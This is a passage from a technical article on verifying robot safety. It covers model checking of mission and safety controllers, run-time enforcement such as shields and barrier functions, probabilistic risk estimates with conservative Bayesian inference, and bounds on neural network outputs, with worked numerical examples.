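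The most direct way to verify that the two models work together is to check each alone and then check them connected. Rafiq, Bishop and Watson (2026), in *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*, did this for a robot that inspects tunnels. They derived requirements from a hazard analysis and turned them into formal properties. They checked the mission logic and the supervisory safety logic separately, then checked their synchronised behaviour using an integrated harness, a model that connects the two. The models cover 29 behaviours for dealing with gas, water ingress, unstable slopes, corrosion and poor visibility. A fault like the store robot's unreachable inspection point would show up only in the connected check, and only if somebody had written a property requiring photographs. The results apply to design models, so the tunnel robot's code and sensors need separate evidence.

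A joint proof gets harder when information flows in a loop. Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, designed a rover that visits unusually hot points on a square grid, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. They identified 25 hazards and wrote 28 requirements, and three requirements at the top concern the rover as a whole:

- **It never runs out of battery.** The model checker proved this from the contracts of two components in under 20 seconds.
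- **It visits every reachable hot point.** Here the agent that picks the next goal depends on a report of whether the rover reached the last one, and that report depends on the agent's previous choice. The proof took minutes on a 3-by-3 grid and hours on a 4-by-4 grid. On larger grids it had not finished after several days.
- **It never hits an obstacle.** This proof was out of reach at the level of the whole system, because there was no model of the vision component.

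For the collision requirement, Bourbouh and colleagues switched to Event-B, a method based on proof instead of enumeration, and showed that the planner never produces a route through a cell marked as an obstacle. The proof holds for a grid of any size, but it covers only marked obstacles. If the vision component misses a pillar, the planner can send the rover into it without violating the proven property.

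Their battery result also depended partly on design choices. They made the remaining charge an explicit output so that they could refer to it in a contract, and they restructured the software to suit the proof. Such changes are much easier to make before the robot is built.

### A patrol robot and a formula that does not match its description

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store and measures radiation at each. A navigator chooses the robot's movements, and a safety wrapper intercepts them. The wrapper has three modes. In Patrol the robot drives at full speed, in Caution it continues slowly, and in Emergency Retrieval it halts until someone fetches it.

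The researchers drew the controllers in RoboChart and wrote assertions for FDR4, a model checker that compares the sequences of events a model allows with those a specification allows. The assertions include checks on the order of the waypoints, mode changes, speed changes, blocked operator commands and low battery. FDR4 confirmed that the wrapper is deterministic and free from deadlock, a result that applies only to the wrapper. The wrapper's model had 209 states, with 415 transitions in the untimed version and 624 in the timed one.

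One assertion requires each radiation reading to be followed by the right speed command (full, slow or zero). It compares only sequences of events, so a wrapper that received a critical reading and then did nothing would pass. Proving that the wrapper is also free of deadlock rules out this case, because a deadlock-free wrapper must always have some event available, and after a critical reading the specification permits only the zero-speed command. The assertion is untimed, so it sets no deadline for that command.

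It is less clear whether the modes themselves are safe. Abeywickrama and colleagues write that Caution mode reduces speed to limit radiation exposure, but at a given dose rate, halving the speed doubles the dose over the same stretch of floor. Emergency Retrieval leaves the robot standing where it took the critical reading. Their discussion calls this mode an immediate withdrawal, but the model includes no withdrawal. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* lists stable radiation levels among the assumptions of a similar nuclear mission, and under that assumption the level would not fall while the robot waited. Driving to the exit, as Luckcuck's rover does, is a better response if the way out is clear and less radioactive.

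To include chance, the researchers built a Markov chain in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Each move has a 1% chance of ending in a forbidden zone. Otherwise the robot takes a new reading, which is a warning in 8% of cases and critical in 2%. One property has the English description that warning-level radiation "always triggers entry into Caution mode". Its formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

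where rad = 1 means a warning reading and sw = 1 means Caution mode. In words, the robot is certain to reach, at some point, a state with a warning reading and Caution mode together.

That is a different claim. The part inside the brackets would be true of a patrol in which the wrapper responded to only one of three warnings, and false of a patrol with no warnings, even though the wrapper did nothing wrong. With the printed numbers, the chance of four moves in a row with only safe readings is (0.99 × 0.90)⁴, or about 63%, so the formula is false for this model however well the wrapper works.

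A closer translation is P ≥ 1 [G (rad = 1 → F sw ≥ 1)], which means that every warning is eventually followed by Caution or Emergency Retrieval. The printed model violates this formula too, this time because of how the two modules interact. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the navigator and the wrapper as synchronised, but the commands that move the robot share no label with those that switch its mode. In this kind of Markov chain, PRISM chooses among the enabled commands with equal probability. After a warning in Patrol mode, the robot therefore has an even chance of driving on at full speed and taking a new reading before the wrapper switches it to Caution. If that reading is safe, as it usually is, the robot does not respond to the warning.

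Both modules follow their own rules throughout. To prevent the problem, the navigator should wait until the wrapper has processed the last reading. The real robot's navigator must also wait if the robot's messages can queue.

Another formula errs in the opposite direction. It is meant to show that nobody uses the operator's controls outside Patrol mode, but it relies on a flag that becomes true when the operator issues a command and never resets. A permitted command in Patrol mode, followed by a switch to Caution, therefore counts as a violation.

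Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, call knowing which properties to specify one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. A quick precaution is to test each formula on three short histories before running the tool: one with no warning, one with a warning and a response, and one with two warnings but only one response. The patrol formula gives the wrong answer on the first and third.

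### Enforcing safety while the robot runs

In run-time enforcement, the safety model instead replaces unsafe commands as they arrive. Benjumea and colleagues built a simple interceptor that does this, and more elaborate designs intercept commands at the same point.

All of them require that, from every permitted state, at least one available action leads to another permitted state, whatever the surroundings do within their assumed limits. If the robot starts in a permitted state and the enforcer always picks such an action, the robot stays safe indefinitely.

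On a wet floor, the store robot's 50-centimetre rule fails this condition because it permits a state with no safe action left. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second and its scanner reads 55 centimetres. The rule permits this state, but the scanner can be off by 5 centimetres, so the true distance may be only 50. With the weaker brakes, the robot needs 35 centimetres to stop, so it ends 15 centimetres from the container even if it brakes immediately.

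In the Simplex architecture, a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when a switching condition is met. The condition must trigger the switch while the baseline can still recover the robot. Proving that the baseline is safe once it has control is not enough, because the task model may already have put the robot in a state from which the baseline cannot recover.

A shield applies the condition one action at a time. Before the mission, a tool takes a model with a finite number of states and deletes the unsafe ones. It then deletes every state from which no action is guaranteed to avoid the deleted states, and repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. At run time, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a deleted state. Suppose a robot is five cells from its charger with six units of charge, and each move uses one unit. Moving one cell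 further away would leave it six cells from the charger with five units, so the shield blocks that move. The rover of Bourbouh and colleagues follows the same logic, heading for the charger if it doesn't have enough charge to follow its route to the goal and then the route from there to the charger.

Shields can also take their safety margins from conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error ranges from past prediction errors.

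For quantities that vary smoothly, engineers use control barrier functions. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At every control step, the enforcer allows only commands that keep

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the less it may approach in one step.

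Ignoring scanner error for now, h for the store robot is the distance to the container minus 0.20 metres, γ is 0.1, and there are ten control steps a second. At a distance of 0.60 metres, h is 0.40, so after the next step it must be at least 0.36. The robot may therefore advance 0.04 metres in a tenth of a second, which is 0.4 metres per second. If the planner requests 0.5, the enforcer issues 0.4. The limit falls to 0.36 metres per second at the following step and keeps falling as the robot approaches. The robot can still reach the inspection point at 0.45 metres, where the limit is 0.25 metres per second, so this enforcer also resolves the conflict that kept the camera out of range.

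The calculation assumes that the robot reaches its new speed at once. If it arrives at 0.5 metres per second on the wet floor, where it can slow by only 0.05 metres per second in a tenth of a second, it advances 4.75 centimetres in that time even under full braking, so no available command satisfies the inequality. The robot could still stop in time, but the barrier no longer guarantees it. A sound design subtracts the braking distance and the distance travelled during the delay from h, so that the enforcer starts to slow the robot earlier. When h is a trained network instead of a formula, someone has to verify that the inequality can be satisfied throughout the region.

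Enforcement takes little computing time. Luckcuck and colleagues report that RoboSC, a tool that generates supervisory controllers for robot software, lengthens the average control cycle by about 957%, which is only 33.5 microseconds. Enforcement affects the mission more, because each override pushes the robot off its plan. The engineer still has to show that the planner can make progress from wherever the enforcer leaves the robot.

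### Checking each plan instead of the planner

A learned planner can produce endlessly many routes, so proving them all safe is usually infeasible, but checking a single route is easy. The store robot's checker could calculate how close each leg comes to each container on the map, require a clearance of 20 centimetres plus a margin for error, and confirm that the battery covers the trip and the return. It could also check that the route includes all four inspection points. Because the checker is a small, rule-based program, an engineer can verify it as a fixed rule. If a route fails the check, the robot requests another or falls back on a stored one.

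The same idea works for other outputs. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a localisation and mapping technique that checks whether a particular estimate is the best possible solution to the underlying mathematical problem, so nobody has to prove that the solver always succeeds. The software can use the estimate if it passes the check; otherwise, the robot needs a recovery procedure.

A checker needs a readable plan, but a network that turns camera images directly into motor commands outputs only the next command. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) develops learned robot systems that keep an explicit structure. One system, LIMP, uses foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, to turn an instruction in everyday language into task constraints and a map of the objects it mentions. A planner works from these, and a person can inspect the interpretation before the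 robot moves. Another system, PACTS, trains skills that predict their effects along with their movements, so the robot can monitor its progress and replan when a step fails. Both systems give a checker much more to examine, but the translation and the predicted effects come from learned models and can be wrong, so a plan can satisfy every constraint that LIMP extracted and still do something the person never asked for.

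Execution is the other weak point. Suppose an approved plan ends 60 centimetres from a container and the robot misses its goal by 43 centimetres, as in the worst of Luckcuck's navigation runs. If the error is towards the container, the robot ends 17 centimetres away unless the safety model intervenes. Plan checking reduces how often the safety model must intervene but does not replace it.

### What the proofs assume about sensing and motion

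| Method | Sensing | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for the waste-store rover | Position estimate is unique; radiation reading is valid | Each part eventually produces its output |
| Pylon drone's rules | Every state variable is correct | Repeated take-off commands eventually lead to flight |
| Pipeline behaviour tree | "Pipeline lost" and "battery low" are accurate | An active task has its intended effect |
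| Inspection rover on a grid | Every obstacle is on the map | Moves go from cell to cell; battery use is predictable |
| Nuclear patrol model | Readings arrive already sorted into safe, warning or critical | Each move uses a fixed amount of charge |
| Simplex and shields | The estimated state is within a known error | The model includes every possible next state |
| Barrier functions | Distance and speed are within a known error | Delay and braking stay within stated limits |
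| Plan checking | The map matches the store | The robot follows the plan within a margin |

Software can monitor some of these assumptions during the mission. Luckcuck and colleagues automatically generate monitors from their contracts, and these added negligible delay over 30 runs. The monitors currently check only guarantees, so when one raises an alarm, the operator cannot always tell whether the software is faulty or an assumption about the surroundings is false. They therefore suggest monitoring assumptions about the environment as well. The store robot could measure its deceleration each time it stops at an inspection point, and lower its speed limit as soon as the floor provides less grip than was assumed in the proof.

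## Calculating the probability that a mission stays within its bounds

The store robot's operator accepts contact with a container in at most one patrol in 10,000. Checking whether contact can ever happen is not enough to show whether the robot meets this bound, because a robot that touches a container once in 50,000 patrols would fail that check and still meet the bound. The engineer needs the probability of contact over the whole mission, which probabilistic model checking calculates from a Markov model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of the method's use, which began with randomised algorithms for computer networks and later spread to airbags, pacemakers, spacecraft and the assessment of safety integrity levels.

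### From one move to a whole mission

In the nuclear patrol robot's Markov chain, each move has a 1% chance of ending in a forbidden zone. Suppose a mission consists of four such moves and the operator accepts a 5% risk. A model checker can calculate the mission's risk by working backwards from the last move. With one move left, the risk is 1%. With two left, the robot either enters a forbidden zone on the first or avoids it and faces a 1% risk on the second, which gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99%. Repeating the calculation gives 2.97% for three moves and 3.94% for four. This is about one percentage point below the operator's limit, so the property P ≤ 0.05 [F forbidden] holds.

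If the robot can return to an earlier state, there is no last move to start from. The tool then writes one equation for each state and solves them together. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the example of a fruit-picking robot. It gets into position with probability 0.9 and then misses the fruit with probability x. After a miss, it starts again with probability r and otherwise gives up. Its chance of success, s, appears on both sides of the equation because a retry puts the robot back at the start:

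s = 0.9 × (1 − x + x × r × s), so s = 0.9 × (1 − x) / (1 − 0.9 × x × r)

If the robot misses 30% of the time and retries after 79% of its misses, it succeeds 80% of the time. Parametric model checking keeps these probabilities as variables in a formula. It suits robots with limited computing power because an engineer can derive the formula before the mission, and the robot only has to insert the latest numbers. For their two test systems, Gerasimou and Zhao needed between a few seconds and about eight minutes to derive the formulas, and milliseconds to evaluate them.

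Retries can also magnify a small error in an input. A robot that repeats a task until it succeeds needs 1 / (1 − f) attempts on average, where f is the chance that an attempt fails. If f is 0.90, it needs 10 attempts, and if f is 0.95, it needs 20. In this range, an error of five percentage points in f can change the estimated battery use by a factor of two.

### When the chances are known only as ranges

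The figure of 1% per move needs supporting evidence, which may show only that the chance lies between 0.5% and 2%. The mission risk then lies between 1 − 0.995⁴ and 1 − 0.98⁴, or between 2.0% and 7.8%, so it could be above or below the 5% bound. Four moves stay within 5% if each carries a risk of at most 1.27%. Until further evidence shows that the risk per move is no higher than this, a cautious operator should treat the bound as unmet.

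An interval Markov model attaches a range like this to each uncertain transition, and the model checker calculates the lowest and highest probability across all permitted combinations of values. The result can be much too pessimistic if the model treats one unknown number as several. For example, suppose the chance that a fire door is open is the same each time the robot reaches it, but is known only to be some value p between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot is trapped if it finds the door open on the way in and shut on the way out, which has a probability of p × (1 − p), or between 16% and 25%. If the model gives the two crossings separate ranges, the chance that the door is open can be 0.8 on the way in and 0.2 on the way out, and the calculated range widens to between 4% and 64%. This range still contains the true probability, so the result is safe, but it may be too vague to use.

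Probability ranges that start at zero need particular care. A robot that keeps retrying an action with a success probability between 0.01 and 0.1 is certain to succeed eventually. If the range starts at zero, the robot may never succeed, and the worst-case probability of eventual success drops from one to zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies models that combine such ranges with choices of action. It shows that standard verification methods extend to these models for a broad class of temporal properties, but with a sharp distinction that depends on the structure of the ranges. It also derives guarantees for ranges learned from samples.

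### Cleaning mooring chains at a wind farm

The wind-farm study by Zhao and colleagues uses interval models during a mission. Heavy chains anchor floating turbines to the seabed, and an underwater vehicle must inspect six of these chains, arranged in a hexagon. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a high-pressure water jet. Currents and poor visibility can make the cleaning fail, and working so close can damage the chain or the vehicle. After a failed attempt, the vehicle tries again or moves on, leaving the chain for a later mission or a human crew.

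The model is a continuous-time Markov chain. Each cleaning attempt ends in success, failure or damage, and the probability that it ends in damage is the damage rate divided by the sum of the three rates. With illustrative rates of 6 per hour for success, 3 for failure and 0.009 for damage, that probability is 0.1%. If the vehicle retries after each failure until the chain is clean, the probability of damage is 0.009 / 6.009, or 0.15%. If the chain is harder to clean than expected and the success rate is actually 1 per hour, the probability with retries rises to 0.9%, although the damage rate has not changed.

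Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle considers plans that state which of the remaining chains it will try to clean. Zhao and colleagues set three requirements:

- The probability of damage during the mission is at most 5%.
- The expected energy use is at most the energy left in the battery.
- Among the plans that satisfy both limits, the vehicle picks one that cleans the most chains, at random if several tie.

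The checker runs on board, independently of the vehicle's main planner, and can forbid a cleaning attempt. In that role it is a probabilistic safety model.

In the run the study reports in detail, the vehicle needed three attempts at chain 3. Eight plans included cleaning that chain, because each of the other three chains could be cleaned or skipped.

| Attempt | Plans within both limits | Choice | Result |
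|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | Clean all the remaining chains | Failed |
| Second | 7 | One of three plans that skip a single later chain | Failed |
| Third | 5 | The only permitted plan that skips just one later chain | Succeeded |

Each failure left the vehicle with less energy, so the second limit tightened. Each failure also showed that cleaning was harder than expected, so the ranges for risk and energy widened. In another run, a fourth attempt at one chain would have pushed the lower end of the range for the probability of a damage-free mission below 95%. No plan was left that met the limits, so the vehicle skipped the chain. An interval that straddles the limit therefore counts as a violation, as it should in a safety model.

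Six yes-or-no choices give 64 plans at the first chain, and five give 32 at the second. Zhao and colleagues timed the step ten times at each chain and found that the time fell by about half after each completed chain. Model checking took nearly all of that time. They judge the time reasonable for this mission, but each additional chain doubles it, and a mission with 12 chains would begin with 4,096 plans.

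The mission was simulated, using rates the researchers chose. The simulation shows that the method can run and that its decisions make sense, but it gives no evidence about the safety of a particular vehicle. Probabilistic model checking has also guided real underwater vehicles. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a sea trial in which vehicles collected data from underwater sensors, and plans made with this method outperformed hand-designed ones. However, that trial concerned how well the vehicles did their job, while the wind-farm limits concern damage.

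Both limits also allow more failures than they seem to. A 5% risk of damage allows one mission in 20 to wreck the vehicle or harm a mooring chain, which few operators would accept. The energy limit applies to average use, so a vehicle whose expected use equals its remaining charge could run out on roughly half of its missions. A limit on the *probability* of running out would be safer, and the same kind of model can express it.

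### Learning rates from a mission

The ranges in the wind-farm model come from Bayesian inference, which starts from a belief held before the data, called a prior, and revises it into a posterior. For regular events such as failed cleaning attempts, the prior consists of a rate λ₀ and a time t₀, which expresses how far to trust that rate. If the vehicle then observes n events in a time t, the new estimate is

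λ = (t₀ × λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Engineers might expect 0.1 failures per hour of cleaning and give this estimate the same weight as 20 hours of observation. If the vehicle then fails twice in five hours, a rate of 0.4 per hour, the new estimate is (20 × 0.1 + 2) / (20 + 5), or 0.16 failures per hour.

Experts rarely agree on one number, so Zhao and colleagues let both parts of the prior be ranges. For example, the expected rate might lie between 0.05 and 0.15 per hour and the trust between 10 and 20 hours. The lowest result is then (20 × 0.05 + 2) / 25, or 0.12, and the highest is (10 × 0.15 + 2) / 15, or 0.23. The range has moved upwards, and its width has grown slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11. The method widens the range deliberately, because the data conflicted with the experts' estimates and the result should be less certain than before. If the vehicle had recorded two failures in 20 hours,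 as the experts expected, the range would have shrunk to between 0.075 and 0.125.

The damage rate has to be estimated differently because the vehicle has never caused damage, and if it did, engineers would change the design and the old data would no longer apply. With no events to count, the result depends heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues therefore require only a probability for each of a few ranges of the rate. They placed roughly 88% on a damage rate below 10⁻⁸, 10% on a rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and 2% on anything higher. Infinitely many priors fit this description. The estimator finds the lowest and highest average rate these priors allow after a time t without damage, given that a rate λ produces no damage in that time with probability e^(−λt).

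The engineers' remaining 2% of doubt affects the estimate most. To make the estimate as high as possible, the estimator places that 2% near a rate of 1/t, because a much higher rate would probably have caused damage already and a much lower one would do less harm. With these figures, the upper estimate is about 0.02 / 0.88 × 0.37 / t, or 0.0084 / t. After ten damage-free hours, it is 0.00084 per hour, thousands of times higher than the 10⁻⁷ that the engineers were 98% sure of. Over another period as long as the one observed, the expected number of damaging events is up to about 1/120. I think the estimator's main merit is showing that an expert's confidence can't replace operating experience.

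The theorem by Zhao and colleagues bounds the *average* rate under any permitted prior. The true rate can be above the estimated range, although they write that it lies inside. In their tests of the estimator for regular events, a prior range that missed the true rate took many observations to correct, particularly when trust in it was high.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The estimator for damage extends conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed for safety-critical software that has run without failing. The engineer states only the part of the prior that evidence can support, and the calculation uses the worst case for the rest. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) brought the method to robotics with an underwater vehicle that searches for a panel and turns its valves. Its Markov chain has separate layers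 for normal operation, unsafe states such as muddy water, and failures. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate the probabilities of catastrophic failures, and gives most of the other uncertain transitions ranges like those in the wind-farm study.

Suppose an engineer is confident to a degree θ that a catastrophic failure from muddy water is impossible, and the vehicle has left that state n times without one. The average failure probability is then at most

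(1 − θ) / θ × 1 / (n + 1) × (1 − 1 / (n + 1))ⁿ

The last factor is close to 0.37 for large n. With 1,000 uneventful exits, the bound depends on θ as follows:

| Confidence that failure is impossible | Upper bound on the average failure probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Depending on θ, the same 1,000 exits support answers that differ by a factor of 100. The method is conservative about everything except θ, so a safety case has to justify the chosen value of θ. A proof can justify some confidence that a small program, such as the Safe-ROS interceptor, never fails, but nothing can justify that confidence for a propeller in muddy water, because hardware wears out.

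For hardware, the engineer can instead start with, say, 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, perhaps because the developers followed a safety standard. This belief is easier to defend, but it doesn't rule out a value just under 0.001, so the upper estimate never falls below 0.001, however many uneventful runs follow. An engineer who has to show one failure in 1,000 demands needs an initial belief about a smaller number.

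In the 2018 experiment, the researchers used 49 earlier missions and a confidence of 90% to estimate the failure from muddy water at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the true value of 10⁻⁵, which they had set themselves. All 50 missions were simulations, with figures based on information from a European project on underwater vehicles, although the abstract mentions data from a real deployment. Before the fiftieth mission, the calculated risk of a catastrophic failure lay between 0.08% and 0.16%. That range includes 0.1%, so it would not have shown whether the mission met a limit of one catastrophic failure in 1,000 missions.

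An operator may care more about whether a robot will complete its next thousand patrols without failure than about its average failure probability, and the first cannot be calculated directly from the second. With 90% confidence that failure is impossible, the chance of surviving any number of further runs is at least 90%. But treating the bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ as a known failure probability and compounding it over 100,000 runs gives a survival chance of about 2%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) instead derives the worst-case probability of future operation without failure directly.

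*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews two extensions that would suit inspection robots. One ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead, so the store robot might patrol an empty aisle before it goes near containers. The other lets engineers keep using evidence after a software change, provided they can justify assuming the change was an improvement.

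### Finding priors that somebody can defend

Few experts can say how often a robot goes from "positioning" to "picking", but they are more likely to know how missions turned out. Gerasimou and Zhao start from statements such as "80% of some 200 similar missions succeeded" and search for transition probabilities that would produce those results. Engineers can then use these probabilities to calculate unmeasured quantities, such as energy use. In a controlled test with the fruit-picking robot, the averages came within 0.004 of the true values.

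That test had only one unknown probability. With two, different robots can produce the same record of successes and failures. A robot that misses 30% of its fruit and retries after 79% of misses succeeds 80% of the time, as does one that misses 20% and retries after 56%. The energy formula gives 2.8 units per fruit for the first and 2.3 for the second. Gerasimou and Zhao accept this ambiguity and return a family of possible priors, from which an engineer can take the most pessimistic. They also found that the search fits badly when experts contradict each other, so a bad fit can warn of contradictions. But they stress that the results hold only if the experts' statements are accurate and the model has the right structure.

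### Where the chain and the robot can part company

The calculated probability covers only the failures included in the model. In the wind-farm model, damage can occur only during cleaning. A plan that cleans none of the six chains therefore has a calculated damage risk of zero, although the vehicle still swims close to all of them. The 5% limit does not cover collisions on the way, and updating the rates during the mission cannot add the missing transitions. The 2018 framework takes its unsafe states and failures from conventional hazard analysis, so it also omits any that the analysis missed.

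A constant completion rate means that the time already spent on a task doesn't affect the chance of finishing it in the next minute. If cleaning takes ten minutes on average, the model gives a 9.5% chance of finishing within the first minute, which is hardly plausible for a chain thick with mussels. An engineer can get more realistic times by splitting the task into successive stages, but this adds states to the model. Failed attempts raise a similar problem, since a chain that is still dirty after two attempts is probably hard to clean. The wind-farm vehicle partly addresses this by revising its rates between attempts.

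The update formula averages old and new data, so after a long calm period it can underestimate the failure rate in a storm. If a robot averages 0.1 failures per hour over 1,000 hours and then fails ten times in a ten-hour storm, the estimate rises only to 0.109 per hour, although the actual rate during the storm is 1 per hour. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a detector for abrupt changes so that the estimator can discount the old data. A software update can change the rates just as suddenly.

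All these calculations start from the robot's estimate of its current state, which can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe a vehicle whose sensor fails to detect muddy water, so it keeps searching as if the water were clear and finds neither the valves nor the mud. They argue that several estimates would then conflict with their priors at once and that the vehicle could treat this as an alarm, but they leave detailed examples for later work. A hidden Markov model handles the problem more directly because it separates the true state from the sensor readings. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents a way to learn such models from data, with ranges in place of single probabilities, and to use them to warn of danger during operation. In its experiments, these monitors were safer and more accurate than ones that learned to classify danger directly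 from the same amount of data.

### What a learned component becomes

A neural network with millions of weights is too large to include in a Markov chain, so the analyst replaces it with a few error probabilities. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The researchers ran the network on 11,108 test images, counted how often each true state led to each estimate, and divided each count by the total for that true state to get the probabilities. In the chain that the model checker analyzes, each true state leads to each estimate with the measured probability, and the controller acts on the estimate. For the store robot, the analyst might replace the image-recognition network with two probabilities, the chance of missing a container and the chance of detecting one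 that is not there.

A single average error rate can be badly misleading. For example, a network might miss a container in 1% of images under bright lights and 10% under dim ones, with dim lights on one patrol in ten. The average miss rate is then 1.9%. If the robot gets into trouble only after three misses in a row, a chain using this average gives a probability of 0.019³, or about 7 in a million. But the lights stay dim for the whole patrol, so the correct probability is 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.1³, or about 100 in a million. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by measuring error probabilities separately for each environmental condition and building a chain for each. Each chain still assumes that misses under the same lighting are independent, which is doubtful for images taken a tenth of a second apart because they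 are nearly identical.

The error probabilities are estimated from a limited number of images, so they should enter the model as ranges. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) construct interval models that provably err on the side of caution, and test them on automatic braking with an object detector in a driving simulator. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) divide the space a robot moves in into tiles and estimate a range for each perception error in each tile.

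This caution can make the guaranteed probability much lower than the observed success rate. In one of their tests, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of a batch, but the interval model guaranteed a success probability of only 58%. The guarantee also depended on tile size. In a separate comparison, tiles one unit wide gave a guaranteed probability of 4%, tiles of 0.75 gave 70%, and tiles of 0.5 gave more than 99.9%. The agent was the same in each case, so a low figure may reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous robot.

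Finer tiles need more data and a larger model. The agent's two-dimensional world already needed 576 tiles, 200 perception samples in each and about 16,000 transitions. An underwater vehicle has three dimensions of position as well as heading and speed. Peper and colleagues name scaling as their method's most obvious limitation. The chain can combine measured error rates into a mission risk, but because it contains no images, it cannot show which scenes cause the errors or whether a slight change in the picture would cause another.

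## Formal verification of neural networks and camera-based control

An analyst has to examine a camera network itself to find out whether a slightly different picture would mislead it. This is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed calculation, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. A neural network verifier takes this calculation, a set of inputs and a required property of the output, and tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output with that property. Testing can't do this because even a small picture has too many variations. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^3,072 possible pictures.

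### Bounding a small network by hand

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number alone. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, p and q, and one output, y:

- p = ReLU(a + b)
- q = ReLU(a − b)
- y = p + q

Suppose that y is a steering correction in degrees and that the robot must never steer by more than 2.5.

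The crudest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step of the network. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so p and q each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This range is too wide to prove the limit because the method treats p and q as independent, although p reaches 2 only when b is 1 and q reaches 2 only when b is −1.

Linear bounds preserve how p and q depend on a and b. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 2) / 2, so p is at most (a + b + 2) / 2 and q is at most (a − b + 2) / 2. When the verifier adds these bounds, b cancels out and y is at most a + 2. Since a is at most 1, y is at most 3, which is a tighter bound but still above 2.5.

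Branch and bound now splits the problem into cases, according to whether a neuron is on (its sum is positive) or off:

1. If p is off, y equals q, which is at most 2. This case is settled.
2. If p is on, y is a + b + q, and the linear bound still allows 3. The verifier has to split again.
3. If p is on and q is off, y is a + b, which is at most 2.
4. If both are on, y is (a + b) + (a − b), or 2a, which is at most 2.

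In every case, y stays within 2, so the robot never steers by more than 2.5 degrees. If the limit had been 1.5, no amount of splitting would have proved it, but a simple search would have found the counterexample a = 1, b = 0, where y is 2.

A network with 30 neurons that can each be on or off has over a billion combinations. Branch and bound is practical only because good bounds settle most branches early, as in the first case above, and because many neurons never switch. A neuron whose sum stays between 1 and 2 for every permitted input is always on and needs no split.

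### Sound, complete, and correct on a real computer

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property or finds a counterexample. Interval and linear bounds on their own are sound but incomplete, since they can fail to prove a true property, as the bound of 3 did. An incomplete verifier is acceptable in a safety case because it only leaves some properties undecided, but an unsound one is not.

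Some tools give up soundness for speed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes SobolBox, an entrant that samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds are acceptable. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound, because the search may miss the true extreme. Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, can fall back on a statistical method for large networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

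Even a sound method usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a robot's computer rounds. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Two programs that run the same network but order the arithmetic differently can therefore produce slightly different outputs. The competition's organisers ran into this problem when they checked counterexamples, so they now require the input to satisfy the specification exactly and recompute the output with one fixed version of one program. If that output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to overrule another tool's proof. They concede that the answer in borderline cases depends on the software.

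One entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other tools, an engineer can prove a tighter limit than the robot needs, such as 2.4 degrees instead of 2.5, and then measure how far the onboard software's results differ from the verifier's. Compressing the network to fit the robot's computer changes the weights, so the engineer has to redo the proof.

### What the tools can solve in 2026

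The competition compares tools on the same problems and on equally priced cloud computers. In July 2026 it had 13 entrants, and its main track had 3,373 problems from 24 sets. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. Excluding one set of 1,080 tiny sentence classifiers, it solved 91%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

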